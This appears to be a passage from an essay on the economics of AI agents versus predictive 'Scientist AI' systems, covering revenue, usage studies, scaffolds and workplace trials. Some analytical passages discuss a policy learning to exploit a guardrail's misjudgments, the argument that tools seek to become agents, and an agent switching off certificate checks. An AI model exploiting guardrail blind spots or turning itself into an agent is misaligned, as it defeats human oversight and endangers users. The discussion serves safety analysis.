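Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That is an annual rate of $68 billion. It fits the trend in *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), which puts Anthropic's run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026.

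Menlo's estimates fit this reasonably well. A 55% share of an $88 billion API market would give Anthropic about $48 billion. Claude Code adds about $15 billion by an outside estimate, for a total of about $63 billion before chatbot subscriptions.

That outside estimate comes from the data company TickerTrends, as reported by 虎嗅网. It starts from Anthropic's statement in February 2026 that Claude Code's run rate had passed $2.5 billion. The estimated run rate then rose to over $6 billion at the end of March, $10 billion at the end of April and $14 billion in June. Growth nearly stopped after that, with the estimate staying between $14.3 billion and $14.5 billion through July and reaching $15.1 billion on August 10. One likely reason is that the programmers who were easiest to win over had already signed up.

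TickerTrends had no official starting figure for Codex, so it estimated OpenAI's revenue from businesses and assumed that 45% of it came from Codex, which gave $8.8 billion. The two estimates add up to $24.0 billion, which matches Menlo's figure for the two products. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the 45% is an assumption and Menlo's figure is for a month later.

OpenAI's figures fit Menlo's less well. TickerTrends' assumption implies that OpenAI's business revenue was running at about $20 billion a year in August. The 31% of the API market that Menlo attributes to OpenAI would be $27 billion, before adding Codex or business subscriptions to ChatGPT. Growth between August and September could explain some of the gap, as could sales of OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which OpenAI does not count the way Anthropic counts its sales through cloud companies. Menlo's estimate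 may also be too high. Removing $16 billion from API access would leave the agent range at 23% to 82%, because both estimates treat API spending as a fixed percentage.

More importantly, Menlo leaves out consumers. You and Bye put OpenAI's run rate at over $40 billion in August, so roughly $20 billion came from outside its business sales, presumably mostly from ChatGPT subscriptions. According to PitchBook's *The State of Consumer AI* (2026), purchases inside generative AI mobile apps grew from under $200 million to $5 billion between about 2022 and 2025.

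Consumers mostly buy a chatbot, although ChatGPT subscriptions now include agents. Counting the $20 billion entirely as spending on answers and adding it to Menlo's total lowers agents' estimated share of spending to between 20% and 73%. Households are therefore a substantial part of the market for answers.

### What people ask for

The largest study of conversations with AI products is *How People Use ChatGPT* (September 2025). Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used software to classify about a million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans. They called a message "asking" if the user wanted information or advice, "doing" if the user wanted a finished output such as an email or a piece of code, and "expressing" if the user wanted neither. About 49% of messages were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. Asking grew faster over the year they studied, and by the end of June 2025 its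 share had reached about 52%, while doing's had fallen to about 35%.

In work-related messages, doing ranked first instead, at about 56%, and much of it was writing or editing. Almost none of this "doing" is an agent's work, because the user still decides whether to send the email or run the code. It would therefore be a mistake to count the 40% as use of agents.

Asking includes requests for a recipe or help with algebra as well as questions about what is likely to happen, so the 49% does not measure demand for a predictor either.

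Anthropic's Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude, instead separates delegation, where the user hands over a whole task, from collaboration, where the user works through the task with Claude or uses it to learn. In the September 2025 edition, delegation made up 49% of conversations in Anthropic's chatbot and collaboration 47%. In the January 2026 edition, which used conversations from November 2025, collaboration was ahead again, 52% to 45%. Chatbot users therefore did not move steadily toward delegation during 2025.

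In business software, by contrast, 77% of API use was delegation in the September 2025 edition. This measures something different from the 80% in the high estimate above, because Claude can be delegated a whole job without taking any action. For example, a program might send Claude ten thousand customer reviews to label as positive or not. If the 16% from Tully and colleagues is roughly right, API customers delegated far more often than they used true agents.

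Both studies mostly predate the surge in agents. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had just over 3 million weekly users at the start of April 2026 and 5 million by June. By late August, Codex and OpenAI's work agent, Work, together had about 20 million, according to internal data that 虎嗅网 cites from CNBC. Some of that growth came from adding Work to the count. In June, about a fifth of Codex users were analysts, marketers, bankers and other office workers, and this group was growing more than three times as fast as developers.

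### Tokens, users and dollars

Chatterji and colleagues counted about 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in July 2025. A year later, OpenAI's agents had 20 million users, less than 3% as many. By that measure, people still overwhelmingly use AI to get answers.

Measuring use by the amount of text processed gives nearly the opposite result. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one account. Menlo, an investor in OpenRouter, reports that agents account for 80% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) processed there. That is roughly seven times as many as human users account for, and about 9% of tokens are unclassified. Agents overtook people in early February 2026. Since then, human use has grown fivefold, but its share has fallen sharply because agent use has grown 37-fold.

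The shop with the failed card payments shows how the measures can differ. Suppose one engineer pastes 4,000 tokens of error logs into a chatbot and gets a 1,000-token diagnosis. Another engineer gives the same fault to an agent, which takes forty steps. The agent's scaffold sends the task history to the model at every step, so the steps average 25,000 tokens each and total a million. Each case involves one user and one repaired shop, but the agent uses 200 times as many tokens. At $0.70 per million tokens, the agent costs 70 cents and the diagnosis about a third of a cent.

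Converting tokens into money is also difficult because prices differ. According to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), businesses paid an average of $0.70 per million tokens for closed models, which only their developers and chosen partners can run, and $0.13 for open models, which anyone can download. Open models therefore handled 19% of American businesses' tokens but received 4% of the money. If agents use cheap models more than people do, their 80% of tokens brings in less than 80% of revenue. Developers also charge less for text that a model has recently processed, which lowers the bill for an agent that rereads the same history at every step. But companies often choose expensive models for difficult coding, so agents' share of revenue could be higher or lower than their share of tokens.

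OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, who build and use agents more than the typical business does, so 80% is probably a high estimate for API spending in general.

By a rough estimate, OpenAI earns about fifteen times as much per user from Codex as from ChatGPT, which helps explain how Codex can bring in so much money with far fewer users. Dividing the $8.8 billion estimate for Codex by its 20 million users gives about $440 per user a year. Dividing the $20 billion earned outside business sales by 700 million ChatGPT users gives less than $30. Both results are imprecise because many people use Codex through a consumer subscription and ChatGPT has gained users since July 2025.

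### From seats to usage

Business software companies have traditionally charged by the seat, a fixed monthly fee for each employee with access. Most business chatbots were first sold this way. A company that buys chatbot seats for 200 programmers at $30 a month pays $72,000 a year, whether they ask one question a day or fifty. The seller can earn more only by raising the price or selling more seats.

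Agents fit this arrangement badly because an employee can start several at once and leave them running overnight, while the seller pays for the computing. Sellers therefore increasingly charge for use, or include an allowance in the subscription and charge for anything beyond it. If each of the 200 programmers uses $300 of agent work a month, the company pays $720,000 a year without adding any employees.

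The share of businesses that pay for AI rose only from 55% to 65% over the year, THE Journal reports, while total spending rose 5.4-fold, so most of the increase must have come from customers spending more. The average business in Menlo's survey spent 4.7 times as much as the year before, but the median business spent only 2.2 times as much, so a minority of heavy users account for much of the growth. SaaStr reports that the average business spent about two and a half times what it had planned on AI, while the median business exceeded its plan by only a fifth.

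Claude Code follows the same pattern within a single product. In the first half of 2026, its active users tripled and the cost per user more than doubled among more than 200 companies tracked by the analytics firm Weave, according to 虎嗅网. Together these increases would have raised spending at least sixfold, while a fixed price per seat would have raised it only threefold.

Charging for use also lets sellers draw on budgets beyond software. Businesses told Menlo that 55% of their additional AI spending was new money, 22% came from software budgets, and the rest came from labor and other budgets. More than half of the software portion went to established companies that converted their customers' existing seats into AI products. Jason Lemkin, the investor who wrote SaaStr's analysis, says his company paid for its agents by not replacing employees who left, and now runs with three people and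 more than twenty agents. This is one small company run by someone who invests in agents, but it illustrates why an agent can sell for more than a chatbot seat.

Under usage billing, revenue may overstate how well agents work. If an agent fails nine times and succeeds on the tenth, the customer pays for all ten attempts, so rising revenue does not show that the work was worth buying.

The seller of a predictor would gain little from charging people by use, because a person can read and act on only so many answers in a day. Software could send it far more queries. For example, a guardrail that checked each of the agent's forty steps in repairing the payment system would generate forty charges.

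## How customers build agents from a question-answering model

A company that sells only answers can still end up supplying agents, because anyone with API access to its model can write a scaffold around it. The scaffold first sends the model a text describing the goal and the situation. For the shop with the failed card payments, the text contains the instruction to get payments working, the error logs and a list of permitted commands. The model returns a proposed action, such as a command to renew the security certificate. The scaffold runs the command, adds the command and its result to the text, and sends the text back to the model.

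```
record = goal + situation + permitted commands
repeat at most 40 times:
    action = model(record)
    if action is "finished": stop
    result = run(action)
    record = record + action + result
```

Only the line with `run` interacts with the payment system. The model answers the same question each time: what should be done next, given this record? The scaffold keeps the record, so the model needs no memory of its own. Scientist AI's lack of memory between queries would therefore not prevent a customer from using it this way.

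### From prompting to training

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) made the loop widely known. It used PaLM, a Google language model, without further training. The prompt contained one to six worked examples, in which a person had written out thoughts, actions and results for a similar task. To answer questions that drew on several Wikipedia articles, the model could search for an article, look up a phrase in it or give a final answer.

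This method's success rates were 34 percentage points higher on a text game about household chores, and 10 points higher in a simulated online shop, than those of systems trained on thousands of such tasks. It did slightly worse on the Wikipedia questions than the same model reasoning without lookups, with 27.4% correct against 29.4%. Yao and colleagues read a sample of the failures and attributed 47% to faulty reasoning. Often the model had got stuck repeating the same thought and action.

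In March 2023 the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a free scaffold that brought the idea to a much wider public. A user typed a goal, and the program used GPT-4 to split it into smaller tasks, then browsed the web and edited files to complete them.

Agents that relied on prompting alone were fragile. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced ReAct's success in the household game to worked examples that closely resembled the task. Even swapping in synonyms could disrupt its performance. Yao and colleagues had already tried to remedy this by training smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 records of successful attempts. On the Wikipedia questions, a trained model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) beat a prompted one with 62 billion.

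AI laboratories have since trained models for agent work on a far larger scale. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success, such as code that passes its tests. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin recalled that models of a year or two earlier knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page, and that fixing this took a lot of extra training. Because of this training, the model now has much of the skill that the scaffold used to supply. A customer who rents such a model gets both its knowledge and its trained ability to act, and a predictor would have to compete with both.

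### Turning probabilities into actions

A predictor does not propose actions, but a scaffold can turn its probabilities into decisions by asking about each possible action and taking the one most likely to succeed:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in C} P(G \mid a, s)$$

Here *s* is the situation so far, *C* is the list of candidate actions, *G* is the statement that the goal is achieved, and *a*\* is the action the scaffold carries out. A rule that picks an action for every situation is called a policy. In the pseudocode, only the line that calls the model changes:

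```
    candidates = propose(record)
    action = candidate with the highest predictor(goal | candidate, record)
```

Suppose the goal is for payments to clear within ten minutes, and the three possible causes still have probabilities of 70% for the certificate, 20% for the update and 10% for the network. The middle columns show the chance of success under each cause, and the last column shows their average, weighted by these probabilities.

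| Candidate action | If certificate | If update | If network | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renew the certificate | 95% | 5% | 20% | 69.5% |
| Undo the update | 5% | 90% | 20% | 23.5% |
| Wait | 5% | 5% | 20% | 6.5% |

The scaffold renews the certificate. If payments still fail after ten minutes, it adds the failure to the record and queries the predictor again. An expired certificate is now a much less likely cause, at about 11%, compared with 62% for the update and 26% for the network. Undoing the update has a 62% chance of success and waiting has 9%, so the scaffold undoes the update. An agent built on an ordinary language model might well have done the same, but the predictor has no preference for working payments, because the goal appears only in the wording of the query.

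That wording needs care because the chance of success also depends on what happens after the action. If the shop has twenty minutes and will try both repairs, its chance of success is 88% whichever comes first. If it waits ten minutes and then renews the certificate, the chance is 72%. *SearchHorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems judge the value of searching for more information, handles this by defining what happens after each choice. At a saved point in an agent's work, a forecaster estimates the probability of a correct final answer if the agent answers immediately and if it is free to search further first. The second estimate covers up to three more searches and whatever the agent does with the results. The difference is the expected gain from searching.

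The query must also specify that the scaffold takes the action, because the result can differ from what usually happens when people take it. For example, shops mostly restore a database from backup when something has gone badly wrong, so records would show payments staying down after many restores. A predictor that reported this pattern would underestimate how well restoring works as a repair. Bengio and colleagues (2026) therefore allow queries about interventions, which concern the effect of an action regardless of what would normally have prompted it.

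### Candidates, queries and compounding errors

A person or a program has to supply the list of candidates. There are more than 10^39 possible twenty-character commands, far too many to score. Bengio and colleagues faced the same problem with scientific experiments in their 2025 paper, and proposed training a separate generator to suggest informative experiments more often than uninformative ones. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agentic scaffold proposes installing a software patch, and Scientist AI estimates the likely benefits and harms before the patch is installed. For most builders, the easiest source of candidates would be a language model already trained for agent work. They would then pay for an agent model as well as the predictor, and accurate scores would not help if the agent model never suggested the right repair.

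An unrestricted generator might also suggest handing the whole job to an existing agent, and an honest predictor might give that suggestion the highest score. *Tools want to become agents*, an older online essay, went further and argued that for almost any goal, the best plan a powerful tool could find would be to turn itself into an agent. A scaffold that accepts only a fixed list of repair commands avoids this problem but loses some of the flexibility that makes agents worth buying.

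The number of queries grows with the length of the plan. If the scaffold scores five candidates at each of forty steps, it sends 200 queries, while an ordinary agent calls its model forty times. At the query size and price used earlier for the forty-step repair, the queries cost $3.50 instead of 70 cents. Comparing complete plans takes far more queries, since five options at each of ten steps make almost 10 million plans. The builder can avoid this by asking the predictor for the chance of success if the agent continues in its usual way, as *SearchHorizonBench* does, but then the predictor has to predict everything the agent will do.

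Small errors also add up over a long task. If each step has a 99% chance of going right, all of 100 steps go right only about 37% of the time:

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

With 99.9% reliability per step, the figure rises to 90%. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) proves a general version of this rule, in which the chance of never losing the goal is the product of the chances of keeping it at each step. A step loses the goal only if success is impossible afterwards. Renewing the wrong certificate wastes ten minutes, but deleting the only copy of the shop's orders may be irreversible. The 37% therefore applies to a task with a 1% chance of an irreversible mistake at every step. An agent that notices and repairs its errors can do much better. The rule applies equally to agents built on ordinary language models.

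Risks accumulate in the same way. If a guardrail allows any action with up to a 1% chance of serious harm, forty actions at that limit carry a combined risk of about 33%. Bengio and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that many individually acceptable outputs could add up to a larger effect, and suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the steps as one remedy. To keep the total at 1%, the shop would have to limit each of the forty actions to about 0.025%, and the predictor would need to estimate very small probabilities accurately.

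### Bengio's extension to agents

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues mainly wanted to avoid this kind of loop. They wrote that turning Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its outputs back was "precisely what we aim to avoid for safety reasons", at least where they wanted a purely non-agentic system. They also warned that asking for action plans could bring back the dangers of goal-seeking, because choosing the plans most likely to succeed resembles maximizing a reward. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio called the intended system "completely non-agentic". In March 2026 Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues still planned, in *The Scientist AI*, to limit both the system's goals and its actions.

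The 2025 paper suggested that if society was going to deploy general agents anyway, a Scientist AI turned into an agent and fitted with guardrails could be a good starting point. By April 2026, building such an agent had become the next step in Bengio's research program after the guardrail. He told 80,000 Hours that an honest predictor can answer questions about whether an action would achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, and that these answers are enough to produce a policy. Wiblin remarked that critics had once objected to the plan because turning the predictor into an agent seemed too easy.

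The safety goal is necessary because the most effective action may be dangerous. Suppose the generator adds a fourth candidate, switching off certificate checks. This might have a 72% chance of getting payments through, slightly more than renewing the certificate, but it would let an impostor pose as the bank and collect card numbers. The scaffold would select this action if it queried the model only about payments, but would probably reject it if it also checked whether card data would stay safe.

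Even with the right question, a search for the highest-scoring proposal tends to find one that the predictor has overrated. Suppose ten repairs each have a true 20% chance of working, and the estimates have random errors of typically 10 percentage points. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 35%. An exact Bayesian calculation would correct for this, but a neural network only approximates one. Bengio worries most that a separately trained policy would learn which proposals the guardrail misjudges, much as people find prompts that get around a chatbot's safety rules. He would use one neural network as both policy and guardrail, estimate how far to trust each answer, and train the policy not to exploit areas where the guardrail is uncertain.

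He would also train the agent without reinforcement learning. It would learn which actions tend to achieve which goals from existing records of what other agents and people did and what happened next. It would be at a disadvantage on tasks nobody had recorded, where an ordinary agent can improve by trying. Bengio and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that their safety argument would not cover a predictor trained on feedback from its own actions. New observations could go into a later training run, so the system could still learn from experience, but more slowly.

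The safety argument does not yet cover any agent built on the predictor. The 2026 paper leaves such agents to future work, and LawZero describes them as a direction of current research. A customer who writes a scaffold around the predictor therefore gets no safety guarantee for the resulting agent.

Extending Scientist AI to agents is a harder research problem, and Bengio has not yet established that the result would be safe. He would have much less reason to take it on if he expected most buyers to be satisfied with predictions. He thinks a guardrail can use less computation than the agent it checks because it specializes in predicting harm, but that an agentic Scientist AI would need about as much as the leading models. He expects most companies to adopt a safe design if it is equally capable, and he thinks his might be more capable because it reasons in a more structured way. Nobody has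 tested that at scale. His apparent view of what buyers want does not affect his claim about science and medicine.

### Who builds agents

Many organizations build at least part of their agents themselves. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* surveyed more than 500 technical leaders in the United States in late 2025. About two-thirds did some of the building: 47% combined ready-made agents with components of their own, and 20% built their own agents from APIs, open-source models or developer toolkits. Another 21% used only ready-made agents.

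In the survey, 57% of organizations reported using agents for multi-stage work, but "agent" probably meant different things to different respondents, and Anthropic sells models to these builders. Menlo Ventures counted deployed systems rather than organizations and got a much lower figure, 16%. A company may run one agent alongside many simpler systems, so the survey does not show that most business AI acts on its own.

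The loop is easy to write, since builders can start from free software such as AutoGPT, LangChain, CrewAI or OpenClaw. In Anthropic's survey, 46% of respondents named connecting agents to existing systems as a main obstacle, and 43% named implementation cost. A predictor would not remove either obstacle, but a company that had already overcome them could fairly easily add a predictor to its scaffold.

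A seller could ban customers from building agents from its model, but the ban would be hard to enforce and would drive away the heaviest users. An engineer comparing three repairs and a scaffold choosing among them can send identical queries. Speed and volume might reveal the scaffold, but an insurer's software may also send thousands of queries an hour without controlling anything. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a system that withholds a prediction when releasing it would add too much risk of harm. That might stop a scaffold that was planning a cyberattack, but there would be no reason to withhold help with an expired certificate.

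Selling predictions to agent builders would bring in some of the API revenue that agents generate, but the builders' customers would still be buying agents, with the predictor as one component. The predictor would compete with models that can propose and choose an action in a single call, so builders would pay for it only if its scores improved the agent's decisions enough to justify the cost of the extra queries. For example, the scores could help an agent decide when to stop. Its scaffold could return the job to an engineer whenever no candidate repair had at least a 50% chance of success. If the scores were well calibrated, this would keep the agent from spending an evening on repairs that were unlikely to work.

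## How human execution limits what advice is worth

A scaffold is one way to act on a predictor's answers. In most workplaces people would act on them instead, and the time they need to do so limits how much the answers can be worth.

Gwern's version of Amdahl's law gives the limit when the machine's part of a job takes no time at all. The general version, which Electric's *Amdahl's law for AI agents* (2026) traces to an observation by Gene Amdahl in 1967, also covers a machine that is merely faster. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of a job by a factor *k*, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

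$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

In a ten-hour job, a person might spend four hours working out what to do and six hours doing it. A predictor that makes the first part ten times faster (*f* = 0.4, *k* = 10) cuts those four hours to 24 minutes, so the job takes 6.4 hours and is 1.56 times faster. An agent that does nine of the ten hours' work ten times faster, and leaves one hour for human review, finishes in 1.9 hours, which is 5.3 times faster.

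A better predictor would add little, because even an instant answer would leave six hours of work, making the whole task only 1.67 times as fast. The agent's advantage is larger but easier to lose, because it depends on how much work people still have to do.

| The ten-hour job | Hours taken | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on what to do | 6.4 | 1.56 |
| Agent, with one hour of review | 1.9 | 5.3 |
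| Agent, with three hours of review | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Agent, with one hour of review, but a person redoes one job in five | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Agent, with one hour of review and three hours of steps that only a person may take | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Agent, with one hour of review after a five-hour wait for the reviewer | 6.9 | 1.45 |

When an agent fails, the job takes the agent's time and an hour of the reviewer's, plus the original ten hours for a person to do the work. If the agent fails 45% of the time, the average job takes 6.4 hours, the same as with advice. However capable it is, an agent also needs permission to act. A company that won't let software change its live payment system has to leave those changes to its engineers.

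Waiting makes a job take longer but doesn't add to anyone's work. With a five-hour wait, the agent finishes later than a person with advice would, but the person using it works for one hour instead of about six. A shop that is losing sales would rather have the advice, while a company with a backlog of invoices would probably rather have the agent.

The human share of the work may not shrink as jobs get larger. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a job as many small decisions, some of which are new to the agent and need human judgment. In this model, the human effort needed to specify, check and correct the work grows in proportion to the size of the job. Better agents lower the effort per decision but don't change this pattern. Human effort stops growing with job size only when nothing in the job is new. Liang derives this result from assumptions rather than measurements, but it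 explains how a very capable agent could still take up much of its users' time.

The formula counts only time. Advice can also lead to a better decision, which may be worth far more than the hours it saves.

### Advice and action in customer support

Customer support offers some of the best evidence, because companies log every chat and can time each part of it. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support workers at a company that was gradually introducing a tool built on one of OpenAI's GPT models. The tool followed each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could send, edit or ignore. Workers with access to it resolved 15% more issues per hour. In the formula, this is equivalent to the advice removing about 13% of the work on each issue.

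Less skilled and less experienced workers gained about 30%. Those with two months' experience did as well with the tool as colleagues with more than six months did without it. The most skilled workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their conversations fell a little. Some of the benefit came from training, since workers who had been using the tool were still more productive during outages than before it arrived. A seller that charged for each suggestion would earn nothing from this lasting improvement.

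Two randomized trials at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, both from 2024, come close to a direct comparison of advice with action. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial of advice, in which about half of 5,940 first-year support workers received suggested diagnoses and solutions. Identifying the customer's problem took about 36 seconds of an average 466-second chat. Using the suggestions shortened that step by 27.6%, which by itself would shorten the chat by about 2%. Chats actually became 4.1% shorter because workers also replied faster later in the chat.

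Even an instant diagnosis would have removed less than 8% of the average chat. Customers took a total of 261 seconds to reply, and workers sometimes had to wait for a seller to approve a solution. Workers also used the tool's suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, so access to the tool shortened the average chat by 1.1%. Customers gave higher ratings, but they came back with the same problem as often as before. Among the top fifth of workers, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose, apparently because the tool disrupted how they switched between concurrent chats.

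Six months later, Alibaba tried an agent that talked to customers and carried out the service steps itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 302 workers supervised the agent while 345 others worked without it. The agent finished 35% of its chats alone, and these were 64.6% shorter than similar chats that people handled. A person took over the other 65%. Those chats took longer than if a person had handled them from the start, by 19% when the problem was beyond the agent's abilities and by 41% when the monitoring software alerted a worker because the customer was frustrated or doubtful.

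Chats that Alibaba considered suitable for the agent became 16.8% shorter on average, but they made up only 5.8% of the total. The average length of all chats fell by 3.2%, and much of that drop came from workers giving more attention to the customers they still served themselves. Rework offset much of the time the agent saved by being fast, and Alibaba's limits on which chats the agent could handle kept the remaining gain small.

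On this measure, the agent did about three times as well as giving workers access to advice, but slightly worse than advice they actually used. The measure is somewhat unfair to the agent, because a chat it finishes alone may take almost none of its supervisor's time. But customers rated the suitable chats 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale, although they were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Both systems are old, and a newer agent would probably need human help less often.

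The formula also holds the human part of a job constant, though that part can get harder when AI does the rest. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a trial in which a chatbot screened out uninterested customers for 40 salespeople. Skilled salespeople benefited most, while less skilled ones took longer to finish their work because the chatbot left them the difficult cases.

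### When the recipient has to choose

Small-business owners have fewer standard answers to rely on than support workers do. Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran a five-month experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya. They gave a randomly chosen group access to a business assistant that used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and compared revenues and profits.

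The assistant had no detectable average effect on entrepreneurs' performance. Those whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. An owner who picks badly from ten plausible ideas may only do worse with a longer list.

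This result is bad for sellers of advice, but it doesn't clearly favor agents. An agent would also have to choose among the ideas, and the experiment didn't test whether GPT-4 chose better than the owners. A predictor might help more than the assistant did. If it gave a price cut a 15% chance of raising profits and longer opening hours a 60% chance, a struggling owner would have some basis for choosing. But the probabilities would have to be calibrated for that shop, which would be difficult with little data about it.

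Companies face a similar choice about where to use AI. *Mapping AI into Production*, a field experiment on 515 fast-growing startups, gave one group information about how other firms had reorganized their work around AI. These startups found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the control group, without wanting to hire more people. Revenue gains were largest at the very top of the distribution, so the typical startup gained less than the average suggests. The information came from other companies' experience, not an AI adviser, but the experiment shows that knowing what to do can be worth a great deal to a firm that can act on it.

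### Patients and chatbots

A model's medical advice can lose much of its value when members of the public have to use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache during an evening at the cinema. Each person had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

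| Share of correct answers | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| At least one relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People given a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as the control group and were less likely to name a relevant condition.

Bean and colleagues used the conversations to find where accuracy was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they had the full description. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Accuracy then fell by at least another 34 percentage points because users didn't include the right condition in their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and users were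 barely better than chance at choosing among them.

Expertise does not ensure that people use AI advice well. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone. Radiologists have had similar trouble combining their own judgment with AI readings of chest X-rays.

A predictor could address part of the problem by giving each condition a probability, so users would not have to guess which suggestion to take seriously, but it would not make a patient mention a stiff neck. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's first message and a well-described case the "preformulation gap", and notes that doctors close it by taking a history. In an older study it cites, doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and history matched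 the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. Software built around a predictor could do something similar by working out which question would change the probabilities most and asking the patient that question.

An agent would have helped less here than the first row of the table suggests. With the full description and the power to book an appointment or call an ambulance, it would have chosen the wrong course of action 44% of the time, compared with at least 56% for people using the chatbots. This improvement hardly justifies letting it act alone.

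Those models date from 2024, and newer ones do better at parts of the task. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested how well five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged how urgently a patient needed care in 17 scenarios. They were right 70.1% of the time when the messages read like a patient's own and 63.6% when the questions followed an exam format. Models therefore don't need textbook wording to give good advice. But no patients took part, so the test could not measure what people forget to mention or whether they follow the advice.

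### Agents and the review queue

In software, agents already write much of the code, and people increasingly check it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double output, measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. Developers used Cursor at first and then mostly Claude Code.

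The company reached its goal after ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. A 1.5-fold increase can be attributed to individual developers' use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, so AI or something else may have caused it. The pull requests also became larger, which suggests that developers did not simply split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

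Between July 2025 and April 2026, the monthly cost of Claude Code per developer rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Anyone who judged the agents' value by their sellers' revenue would have greatly overestimated the improvement in output.

Meanwhile, the company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Changes that the company labeled as written by AI took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same developers.

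The company dealt with the queue mainly by handing reviews to AI. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, but the share that at least one person reviewed still fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People wrote comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They warn that these measures would not detect slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain.

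So the one hour of review in the ten-hour example is partly a choice. A company can cut it to six minutes, which makes its agent look almost twice as fast until an error gets through. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found signs of the same choice in public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did. That gap disappears when each contributor gets equal weight, so a small number of prolific people probably account for it. For people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before they had agents, to below 30%. Their changes had always been reviewed less often than other people's.

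A predictor could be useful here. Suppose agents produce 1,000 changes a week, 50 of them faulty, and reviewers have time to read 200. If they pick at random, they will see about 10 of the faulty ones. If they instead read the 200 that a predictor rates most likely to be faulty, they might see 40. The company would get safer software without hiring anyone, though revenue from the predictor would again depend on the growth of agents.

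### From code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the gain remains by the time developers publish something. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI now may be using it privately.

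Their results cover three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive agents that write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents that work on a task alone. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

| Measure of output, all three tools together | Multiple of output without AI |
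|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

People still have to decide what to build, review the changes and prepare each release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. This is close to the 0.3 Jones and Tonetti assumed for the whole economy, so here too even unlimited free code would bring only a finite gain.

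Demand may limit the gain further. More new apps appeared in most of the four app marketplaces in the study, but total use of new apps during their first three months did not rise. Either many of the additional apps were poor or users had not found them yet. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, which can be valuable with only a dozen users.

These results weaken the case for agents less than they seem to. Autocomplete is the closest of the three tools to advice, since the developer decides whether to accept each suggestion. It raised releases by about 10%, and adding agents brought the increase to 30%. Developers with agents produced twice as many commits as those with autocomplete alone, but only about 18% more releases. A software company might happily pay for that 18%, but the gain is much smaller than the increase in code would suggest.

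### Where people can keep the execution

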